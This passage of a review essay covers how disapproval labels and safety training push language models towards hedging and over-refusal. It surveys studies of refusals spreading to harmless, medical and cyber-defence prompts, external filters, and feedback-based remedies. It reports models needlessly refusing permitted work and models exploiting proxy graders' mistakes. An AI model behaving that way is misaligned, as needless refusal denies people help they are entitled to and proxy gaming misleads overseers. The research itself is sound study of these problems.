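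Even a slight preference for confidence could make the correct answer score higher than the hedge. Suppose each disapproval subtracts 1 point and a plainly stated answer gets a bonus of $b$. The correct answer (A) draws disapproval 10% of the time and the hedge 2%, so A scores higher on average once $b$ is above 0.08. The naproxen answer (B) draws disapproval 60% of the time, so it scores higher than the hedge only if $b$ is above 0.58.

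Between those values, the correct answer scores higher than the hedge, and the hedge scores higher than the naproxen error. A moderate penalty for hedging can therefore make hedges informative, because they are worth using only when the risk of error is high. Above 0.58, the confident error scores higher than the hedge, and the incentive resembles that of a test that rewards guessing. The model also has to tell risky answers from safe ones, and training doesn't always teach it to. Bottman and Oblomkov's model, for example, learned to abstain even on problems it had solved in every attempt.

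Rewarding completeness can have a less predictable effect. Suppose the judge still flags 5% of claims, but each right claim now earns a small reward. Adding a claim always improves the average score if the reward is more than a nineteenth of the penalty for a disapproval. With a smaller reward, the result depends on how many claims the answer already contains. The penalty is the same for one error as for five, so each extra claim adds less risk than the one before.

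If each right claim earns 0.04 points, for example, an answer with two claims scores worse than saying nothing, but one with twenty claims scores better than either. Each added claim lowers the score until the answer has about six, and raises it after that. The same judges and rewards could therefore push a terse model towards saying nothing and a talkative one towards saying more.

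## How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Training a model to refuse one question also changes its answers to others, because the same parameters produce all of them. This is useful when the model learns to refuse reworded versions of a dangerous request. But it can also learn to refuse harmless questions that look dangerous, which is called over-refusal.

### How an update on one question changes the answer to another

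Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied this spread with the theory that Ren and Sutherland had used to explain the squeezing effect. Squeezing concerns different responses to one prompt. The same theory also predicts how training on a prompt $x$ with response $y$ changes the probabilities of all responses to another prompt, $x'$:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

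Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training prompt, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The similarity kernel $\mathcal{K}$ compares how the logits for the two prompts depend on the model's parameters. It is large when a parameter change that alters the answer to one prompt also alters the answer to the other.

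Suppose a trainer teaches a model to refuse a question about poisoning someone with warfarin, and the update adds 3 to the log-odds of refusing it. If the kernel scales the update, and the patient's question about ibuprofen has a similarity of 0.5 to the warfarin question, the log-odds of refusing the ibuprofen question rise by half as much, or 1.5. The chance of refusing it would then rise from 15% to 44%, although nobody trained the model on that question. With a similarity of 0.1, it would rise only to 19%.

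Two questions can be similar in this sense even if no person would confuse them. Lu and colleagues include "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a program, among their examples of "seemingly toxic" prompts.

Researchers trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of toxic prompts, and the smallest to about 75%. But all three also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that seemed toxic, with rates of 21% to 34% on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions with alarming wording. Partway through training, one model's probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10%.

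The kernel between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts was large and hardly changed during training. The models learned to refuse without getting better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

Lu and colleagues therefore added a stage of contrastive learning before the safety training. Contrastive learning pulls a model's internal representations of similar examples together and pushes those of different examples apart. They used 500 toxic prompts and the 250 XSTest questions as examples. The table shows the effect on prompts from *OR-Bench* (2024), a general benchmark of 80,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

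| Model | Harmless prompts answered, safety training alone | Harmless prompts answered, with contrastive stage | Safe responses to toxic prompts, safety training alone | Safe responses to toxic prompts, with contrastive stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

Adding the XSTest questions, with answers, to the ordinary safety training instead worked less well. It raised Qwen2.5-7B to only 53% and didn't help the other two models on this benchmark. But the contrastive stage lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 56% to 51%, and a judge model slightly preferred the answers of the version without that stage.

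The remedy also depends on someone knowing which alarming-sounding prompts are harmless. A dataset of disapprovals doesn't contain that information unless judges also mark needless refusals.

These experiments made written refusals more likely, whereas a disapproval label makes a response less likely. The theory covers both cases because a penalty changes the sign of the update but not the kernel. Penalising the naproxen answer could make the model less likely to recommend naproxen to anyone on a blood thinner, which would be good, but also to someone with a sprained ankle who takes no other medicine. Lu and colleagues didn't test penalties, so this is an inference from the theory.

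### Refusal sentences and reasons

A typical refusal in safety training data combines a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", with an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the two to find out which causes false refusals. They trained four models on the same 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the replies.

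The results for Llama-3.1-8B are below. OKTest is similar to XSTest, and the last two columns show how often the model complied with really harmful requests.

| Replies to harmful requests in training | XSTest questions answered | OKTest questions answered | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
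| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock sentence nearly doubled the share of XSTest questions that the model answered. Reasons worked best when they were specific. For a request about making counterfeit money, the specific reason was that counterfeiting is illegal, while the general one referred only to "this kind of behavior". Removing the stock sentence also slightly increased compliance with harmful requests on MaliciousInstruct, but the models trained on reasons alone resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) about as well as those trained on both parts.

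The model trained to give a reason after the stock refusal sentence answered fewer harmless questions than the one trained on the sentence alone, perhaps because the reply was already committed to refusing before the reason came. Moving the sentence to the end of the reply raised the XSTest figure from 39% to 60%.

The wording of the refusal was only part of the problem. When Kim and Kim replaced the stock sentence with "Thank you for asking!", the model still answered only 44% of the XSTest questions. Using 15 differently worded refusals raised the figure to 55%. Any fixed opening seems easy to learn because the model only has to recognise when to use it, and a single word in the request may be enough of a cue.

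Kim and Kim's inspection of 79 XSTest questions supports this explanation. They looked at which parts of each question most affected the model's response. In the model trained on reasons alone, these were meaningful 99% of the time. In the model trained on both parts, they were meaningful only 9% of the time and isolated risky words 61% of the time.

In another test, Kim and Kim trained a separate model for each of several words, such as "drug" or "shoot", and attached the refusal sentence only to training requests that contained the word. Each model then answered fewer harmless questions containing its word. For "shoot", the share answered fell from 88% to 72%. The result for "money" is less convincing. That model answered 36% of the harmless money questions, down from 60%, but the models trained to refuse on other words answered only 42% of them. With 50 questions per word, the difference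 between 36% and 42% is three questions.

A disapproval label leaves out the specific reason, which is the part that helped most in these experiments. If judges often disapprove of answers that mention warfarin, a model that isn't told why could learn to treat the word as a cue to refuse.

The comparison is limited because Kim and Kim trained their models on written refusals, which gave the models a stock sentence to copy. A label doesn't provide one, though most chatbots already have one from earlier safety training.

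### When "I don't know" and "I won't say" overlap

A disapproval label with no reason attached doesn't show whether the judge objected to an error or to a danger, so a model can't learn from it when to say "I don't know" and when to refuse on safety grounds. Models' internal representations of these two kinds of refusal may also overlap.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal in six models. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: a question the model couldn't know the answer to, a request it shouldn't fulfil, and a harmless, answerable version of each. For both kinds of refusal, they measured how the model's internal state differed between the refused prompt and its harmless version. The two differences pointed in similar directions, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to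 0.79, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

They then trained simple classifiers on these internal states. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also distinguished unknowable questions from answerable ones with 81% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on unknowable and answerable questions recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. Safety refusal therefore seems to involve more of what the two have in common than the response to unknowable questions does.

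If so, training a model to avoid dangerous answers might also make it say "I don't know" more often about things it does know. The classifiers don't establish this, because they show what information is present in the model, not how further training would change its behaviour. More direct evidence comes from the study's preparation, when Son and colleagues trained models for safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second. The models lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers to factual questions. The reverse order preserved both general ability and factual accuracy, so a developer could avoid the problem by changing the order of training.

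### Refusing people who defend computer systems

Defenders and attackers in cybersecurity use the same vocabulary and study the same tools, so a model that has learned to refuse help with attacks can easily refuse help with defence too. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from an authorised defender. The three models tested refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

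The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of prompts without them. They most often refused requests to make systems harder to attack (43.8%) and to analyse malware (34.3%), but refused no requests to analyse logs.

The models seemed more likely to refuse when a prompt said the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of prompts with phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side) or the competition's name, compared with 11.6% of prompts without them. When a prompt contained both an offensive term and a claim of authorisation, they refused half the time. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such claims may draw attention to a request's sensitivity, or that models have learned to associate them with jailbreaks, in which attackers often pretend to be security researchers. Some suspicion is reasonable because a model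 usually cannot check the claim, but there seems to be little reason for an honest explanation to count against the user.

The researchers also rewrote refused prompts to remove the claim of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This drop may overstate the effect of removing the claim, because they rewrote only the refused prompts. The rate could therefore only fall, and a model might have answered some of those prompts on a second attempt even unchanged.

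A prompt's overall meaning predicts refusal better than the presence of particular terms. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained offensive terms or claims of authorisation scored 0.57, while one given a numerical representation of the prompt's overall meaning scored 0.83. Refused prompts also tended to be close in meaning to other refused prompts. We would expect this if refusal spreads by similarity, although the study didn't examine how the models were trained.

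The study probably overestimates refusal rates. It detected refusals by searching for set phrases, and in a check of 200 responses, the search marked 50% as refusals while human reviewers marked 35%. The phrases included "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. The error may therefore be largest for the tasks with the highest reported rates, and it could explain some of the gap between prompts with and without offensive terms.

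All three models date from 2024, so the results may not describe current ones.

### Medical questions that look harmful

Evidence on medical over-refusal varies widely with the kind of question. *CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of more than 18,000 medical prompts at four levels of harm, from harmless to highly harmful. Many are disguised with role-play, indirect questions or a code that swaps words. The disguises made harmful prompts look safer, as intended, but also seemed to make harmless ones look suspicious. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is why models had the most trouble with prompts at the two extremes.

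The benchmark sorts responses into "accept", "caution" and "refuse". On a harmless prompt, only "accept" earns a point. A refusal earns a full point at each of the other three levels, so a model that refused everything would score about 0.75 if the levels were equally common.

*Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (Nghiem, Panda and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these medical studies to training on disapproval labels. The researchers used the CARES score to train four small models, labeling a response 1 if it earned a full point and 0 otherwise. They trained each model on those labels with KTO, which uses single responses marked good or bad, and then on pairs of good and bad responses with DPO.

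After one round, the safety score of Meditron-8B, a model with extra medical training, rose from 0.57 to 0.81. But the model also refused or gave only a cautious response to 79% of harmless prompts, up from 17%. A model that refused everything would have a safety score only slightly below 0.81.

This happened even though the labels marked needless refusals as bad. One likely reason is that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so refusing was usually right. Meditron also judged its own responses during this round, which may have added errors. The effect varied by model. Mistral-7B's rate of needless caution rose only from 17% to 23%, and the changes in the two Llama models ranged from a 44% fall to a 25% rise. Letting judges penalise refusals may therefore not be enough if harmless questions are too small a share of the training data.

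In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on harmless health prompts near the boundary of what a model should refuse. They had a language model rewrite 2,306 harmful prompts into harmless ones, then kept 31,920 results that at least four of seven safety classifiers labeled harmless. On the 1,000 hardest prompts, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1%, and Qwen-Max refused 0.1%. Several models with medical training refused less than 15%, but they also refused fewer of the harmful prompts.

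These rates don't show how often a model refuses health questions in general. The researchers chose the 1,000 prompts because at least ten of the same 30 models had refused each one. The average refusal rate therefore had to be at least 33%, and it was 42%.

Some of the refusals may also have been correct. One supposedly harmless prompt is a request for a scheme for "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story". Dermoscopy is the examination of skin with a magnifying device, and melanocytes are the cells in which melanoma begins, so the scheme appears meant to make skin images support a false diagnosis. Fifteen models refused the request. Zhang and colleagues interpret these refusals as a conflict between safety training and medical ability, but a careful doctor might have refused too.

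It is also unclear whether safer models have to refuse more harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues report that *OR-Bench* found a correlation of 0.88 between models' safety and their over-refusal. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found essentially no correlation (−0.10) between how often 72 models carried out harmful instructions and how often they refused harmless ones. The models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average, though Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

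The difference may come from the prompts, since *OR-Bench* selects harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Lu and colleagues found that refusals of toxic and seemingly toxic prompts rose together as they trained a single model. That result is compatible with a lack of correlation between models, because developers use different data and methods, and some may have found ways to improve safety without refusing more harmless prompts.

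By contrast, four commercial models rarely refused ordinary medical questions in *HealMed* (2026), a benchmark in nine languages reviewed by 23 physicians and other medical experts. Each model gave 3,600 responses to open-ended questions. GPT-4o refused 16 times (0.44%), GPT-5.4 twice, o4-mini once and Gemini-3-Flash never. None of the four refused a question in English, and most of GPT-4o's refusals were in Swahili and Zulu.

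*HealMed* counts a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declines and gives no substantive information. A vague response that refers the patient to a doctor could therefore count as an answer, so the low refusal rates don't rule out blanket hedging. They do make it unlikely that these models often refuse ordinary medical questions outright, and the warfarin question is much closer to an ordinary medical question than to a disguised request for false evidence. However, these four models, like other commercial models, learned from far more than disapproval labels.

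### Blocks from outside the model

A refusal can also come from a separate filter that checks prompts or responses and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous. In that case, the refusal rate reflects the filter's behavior rather than what the model learned in training.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, show how easily harmless requests could be confused with harmful ones. They tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on eight medical benchmarks. On six of them, it refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of questions. The highest rate was on RareBench, where the task is to suggest diagnoses from a list of symptoms. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused none of the RareBench questions.

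Fable 5's refusals on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, look at first like an extreme case of learned over-refusal. The model refused 17.4% of the questions. These refusals had little to do with difficulty, and 92% of them were on questions from the part of the exam that covers basic science. Fable 5's accuracy was 96.6% on the questions it answered, but 79.7% if refusals count as wrong answers, well below the 95.0% of its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

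But judging by the logs, something outside the model seems to have blocked the responses. On RareBench, every refusal had no text, only a refusal code, whereas a learned refusal is normally a sentence the model wrote. On one set of specialist exam questions, 266 of the 305 refusals were also empty. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, so the model had been answering when the block took effect. Removing the opening line about assisting a specialist physician still left 91% of the refused RareBench questions blocked.

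Okonkwo and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Anthropic describes a filter for dangerous biology and chemistry, but routine lists of symptoms are well outside its stated purpose. According to Anthropic's documentation, blocked questions should also go to Opus 4.8. The logs list Fable 5 as the model for all 1,945 refusals and contain no record of a handover to Opus 4.8.

The Fable 5 results are therefore not evidence that training, with disapproval labels or otherwise, taught the model to refuse. Outside researchers studying learned refusals should at least record the technical code and any partial text with each response. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help", as Campbell et al. and Zhang et al. did, would miss a block that returns no text.

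## Ways to put back the missing information

A disapproval label leaves out how bad an answer was, why it was bad and what a better answer would be. Developers can add this information and also reward usefulness, but they need an expert, a user or another model to supply what the labels lack. The model being trained will also learn that source's mistakes.

### Rewarding usefulness as well as safety

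For GPT-5, OpenAI changed its safety training so that a bare refusal scores badly. Earlier models had learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that rewording a request can change that decision. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting firework material from a distance, then refused a reworded request for the same figures.

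The new method scores the response instead of judging the request. One reward model gives each response a safety score, $s$, and another gives it a helpfulness score, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r=h\cdot s$$

A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 0 and a borderline one gets an intermediate score, so the reward reflects how bad a response is. A response can count as helpful either by doing what the user asked or by explaining why the model won't and offering safe alternatives.

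The table applies the formula to three requests, with made-up scores.

| Request | Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin? | Correct answer | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| | Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| How much warfarin is dangerous? | Detailed figures that could help a poisoner | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| | Signs of an overdose and where to get help | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
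| | Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| How can I poison a relative with warfarin? | Instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Refusal with a reason and a crisis line | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| | Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

A bare refusal is perfectly safe every time, but a more useful safe response always beats it.

In OpenAI's version, safety means following a content policy, so an answer that mistakenly recommends naproxen might still count as safe. A medical developer could replace the safety score with the chance that a judge finds no error. Suppose helpfulness is 0.8 for the correct answer (A), 0.6 for the naproxen answer (B), 0.3 for the hedge (C), 0.1 for the refusal (D) and 1 for the expert answer (E). The average rewards are then 0.72, 0.24, 0.29, 0.10 and 0.95. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the expert answer's share rises from 5% to 66%, and the correct answer's share rises to 33%. With disapproval alone,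 the hedge and the refusal together had 74% at the same $\beta$. But scoring helpfulness in medicine takes expertise. The formula also doesn't measure whether an answer's stated confidence is accurate, which requires a scoring rule such as the Brier score.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and had a model grade four responses to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored over 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. The gains on other prompts were small but significant.

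The large gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the scoring scale. A bare refusal scores 1 and a concrete, appropriate alternative scores 3, so a model trained to offer alternatives was almost bound to improve. Human ratings are better evidence. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%.

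The biology case study used 620 prompts, including some that only looked dangerous. The two versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful. Yuan and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with o3 and found that 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe biology responses posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These models differ in much more than their safety training, so the new reward may explain only part of that improvement.

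Independent tests suggest that models still often fail to respond this way. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses 115 sets of prompts, each presenting the same task with harmless, ambiguous and malicious intent. It multiplies helpfulness by a pass-or-fail safety score. GPT-5.4 had the highest average of the 20 models tested, at 0.56. Malicious prompts lower that average because they leave little room for useful help, but GPT-5.4 scored only 0.63 on the ambiguous ones. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models on images as well as text, the GPT-5 family had the highest average rate of safe completions, at only 7.9%.

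Uppaal and colleagues also found that answering in general terms often isn't safe. An answer with no instructions can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point that helps an attacker. Responses were much less likely to be unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that task. OpenAI's demonstrations include high-level answers to restricted questions, so a developer who copies the method should check whether such answers are safe in its own domain.

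### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Another way to make a reward more informative is to apply it only to the part of a response it concerns. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, did this with a model that reasons in writing before it answers. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the reasoning for exploring harmful ideas, up to a limit, and the answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness. They expected a model that had thought through the harmful reading of a request to be better at telling whether the request was really harmful.

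Adding the two rewards for harmful prompts and applying the total to the whole text made training go wrong. Answers quickly became as safe as they could be, so the model could increase its reward only by making its reasoning more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the text solved the problem.

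The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety under attack and willingness to answer harmless prompts. A version with the summed reward scored 0.910, and one rewarded only for its answers scored 0.892. All three received the helpfulness reward on harmless prompts, so these gaps don't show how much that reward contributed.

The measure is also lenient. It is the quadratic mean of the two rates, $\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}$, so a model that refused everything would score 0.71. Any response that isn't a refusal counts as willingness to answer, so a model could score well by hedging.

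### Training on written comments

Even a detailed score leaves out the reason for it. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two responses, one redundant but correct and the other compact but full of typos. Both might score 0.8, though they need different changes.

The simplest way to use a comment is to have a model revise its answer and then train on the revision. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) tested this on summaries of Reddit posts in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. For each of 5,000 summaries, a worker described the most important fault. A version of GPT-3 wrote five revisions, then picked the one that best followed the worker's comment. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to write the chosen revision from the post alone.

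| Method | Preferred to a human-written summary |
|---|---|
| Model that wrote the first drafts | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the first drafts | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuning on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuning on revisions | 31.3% |
| Fine-tuning on revisions, then picking the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

Fine-tuning on unrevised drafts accounts for more than half of the gain from 22.5% to 31.3%. The result in the last row comes from a separate evaluation and also relies on a reward model, trained on human comparisons, to select among the 64 summaries. Selecting with that reward model worked better than fine-tuning on revisions, even when the summaries came from the original model. Comments therefore worked best when added to comparisons, although generating 64 answers to every question takes a lot of computation.

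The comments helped models fix specific faults. The model fixed a summary's main fault 57.4% of the time with the comment and the selection step, compared with 30.8% when it revised without seeing the comment. People preferred even the revisions made without comments to the first drafts in 59.4% of comparisons, so some of the apparent learning from feedback may come from trying again.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* combines written critiques with rewards. Llama-3.1-8B answers a question, a much larger model critiques the answer, and Llama tries again with the critique in its prompt. Users want a good answer on the first try, when there is no critique, so the researchers developed two ways to train the model on critiques so that its first answers improve.

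One method trains the model to give the improved second answer on its first attempt. It compares the reward for each second attempt with the average reward for the first attempts. If 20% of first attempts are right and every second attempt is right, each second attempt scores 0.8 above the average, and training makes it more likely. Comparing the second attempts only with each other would teach the model nothing in this case, because they all have the same reward. The other method trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer.

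| Task | Before training | Reward alone | Learning from second attempts | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing (out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were largest on tasks that the model could hardly do at first, where negative-only training tends to fail. To test whether the reasons mattered, the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Learning from second attempts then worked less well on both tasks they tried, logic puzzles and mathematics. This is some of the most direct evidence that models learn more when a verdict comes with a reason. But the critic had 235 billion parameters, so it could pass on knowledge that the smaller model lacked. A medical model would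 likewise need a critic that knows more medicine than it does.

Luo and colleagues train a model without rewards, using answers paired with the comments they received. The model learns which answers go with which comments, so the user can then ask for an answer that would earn a particular comment. In theory, the method multiplies each answer's starting probability by the chance that it would receive that comment, then rescales the results so they sum to one.

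Suppose judges would write the comment "correct, and specific enough to act on" about 90% of the time for the expert answer, 85% for the correct warfarin answer, 35% for the naproxen answer, 2% for the hedge and never for the refusal. The correct answer's share rises from 25% to 58% and the expert answer's from 5% to 12%, while the hedge's falls to 1%. The naproxen answer's share stays near 29% because many judges still miss the error. A richer comment can remove the incentive to be vague, but it can't reveal a mistake the judge didn't notice. In early experiments, the method matched or beat standard training on rewards.

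### Stretching a small number of expert comments

Reinforcement learning can require far more judgements than experts have time to make. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use expert comments to improve a proxy, a cheaper model that grades answers in the expert's place. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The model trains against the proxy's scores for a while.
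2. The expert comments on a sample of the model's latest answers.
3. The researchers update the proxy with those comments, and training continues.

The second step matters because the model gradually learns to exploit the proxy's mistakes. If the proxy isn't updated, the expert's opinion of the answers soon starts to fall even as the proxy's scores rise.

The researchers updated the proxy either by rewriting its instructions or by fine-tuning it on the expert's written judgements. For each method, they measured what share of the improvement from direct training on expert scores it achieved. Direct training used roughly 100,000 expert judgements.

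| Task and model | Proxy update | Improvement achieved | Reduction in expert judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories, Qwen3-8B | None | 8% | – |
| | New instructions | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| | Fine-tuning, small dataset | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| | Fine-tuning, large dataset | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Research plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | 39% | – |
| | New instructions | Up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
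| | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Fine-tuning worked well on both tasks, but new instructions didn't help the stronger model. The expert's written comments were essential. A proxy trained only on the expert's scores, with as much data as the large fine-tuning run, became unreliable within 200 steps of every update. A proxy trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both.

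These experiments used a stronger Claude model in place of a human expert, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Even the smallest fine-tuning run on stories began with 3,000 judgements and added 1,500 at each update. If each judgement took 18 minutes, as in the study of hospital notes, a single update would bring the total to 1,350 hours of expert work. A hospital couldn't easily reduce this by choosing the most informative answers for review, because such choices worked no better than random ones in Ye and Benton's tests of new instructions.

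### Turning bad answers into better ones

A disapproved answer is often mostly right, so repairing it can take less work than writing a new one. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) automated the repairs with a system called JUICER, described in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*. They used the chatbot conversations from Xu and colleagues' study, keeping all the written complaints but only 20% of the labels and human-written corrections, because people seldom provide labels or corrections in normal use.

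JUICER first uses the available feedback to train a classifier that recognises bad replies and a corrector that rewrites them. The classifier then labels the replies that nobody marked. For each bad reply, the corrector uses the person's complaint to write 60 possible replacements, and the classifier picks the best or rejects them all. Finally, JUICER trains the chatbot on the good replies and the corrections.

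BlenderBot 2's share of good replies rose from 33.2% to 41.9%, compared with 39.4% after training on the human-written corrections alone. The share reached 45.5% when the chatbot also learned to avoid the bad replies. With every label and human correction available, the best result was 47.0%, so the system recovered most of the improvement that the missing feedback would have provided.

That success depended on the complaints. The classifier was about 95% accurate when it could see the person's next message, which explained what was wrong with any bad reply, but only about 75% accurate without it. The corrector also did worse without the complaint. On conversations from a real deployment, where people didn't always explain themselves, the classifier was only 60% accurate even with the next message. And a complaint like "You are talking nonsense!" identifies a bad reply without helping to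 fix it. A developer who has only disapproval labels would have even less information to work with.

Meta researchers, including two who had worked on JUICER, later applied the idea to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that users tried again with some feedback on the previous answer in 26.5% of their messages, and gave praise in only 1.25%. Their method has a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer using the user's message. It discards rewrites that a reward model scores below the original, then uses DPO to train the model to prefer the remaining rewrites to the original answers.

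They also tested how much a very small hint could help. They took 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems and simulated users who pointed out the faulty step without explaining or correcting it, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. A pharmacist could give the same kind of hint in a few seconds by highlighting the sentence about naproxen. The highlight would also let a developer penalise the recommendation but not the correct warning.

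### When the correcting model doesn't know better

A comment or a highlight helps only if the correcting model can fix the problem. Scheurer and colleagues asked models of several sizes to remove specific offensive words from a sentence. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence in 36% to 39% of cases, while none of the smaller ones exceeded 8.2%. Shi and colleagues used an untrained 3-billion-parameter model to make the corrections. Training the chatbot on them did not increase the overlap between its replies and human-written ones (14.4 before and 14.2 after, on the study's scale).

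Some newer models still struggle to use feedback. In coding tests from *Seq@K* (2026), 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts were identical to the attempt that had just failed. The figure was 6% for DeepSeek V3.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same code. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns of the opposite problem, that training on comments can teach models to follow incorrect ones.

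A plausible but wrong correction is harder to filter out than a revision identical to the original. A weak corrector told that naproxen was a bad suggestion might replace it with aspirin, which also raises the risk of bleeding when taken with warfarin. Training on that correction would directly make a new dangerous answer more likely, which a disapproval label alone wouldn't do.

Checking the corrections reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose 80% of a model's corrections are right, and the checkers, like the judges in the warfarin example, reject 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Of every 100 corrections, 72 right ones and 8 wrong ones would pass, so a tenth of the training examples would still be wrong. If only half the original corrections were right, 31% of the training examples would be wrong. Checking a sample of corrections shows how common errors are, but fixing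 the errors requires checking every correction.

Money is another constraint. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on data and human evaluation for short summaries, which need no specialist. They also asked each worker to write an ideal summary, and people preferred the workers' summaries to those already on Reddit 72% of the time. So non-experts can provide good demonstrations of everyday writing, but demonstrating a good answer about a drug interaction requires a pharmacist.

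### Hazardous text in the training data

In OpenAI's method, a model reads the safety policy and writes demonstrations on hazardous subjects such as pathogens, so people don't have to. A second model then removes the unsafe ones. The method depends on the second model recognising dangerous details, which can be hard in the fields where developers most want to avoid mistakes.

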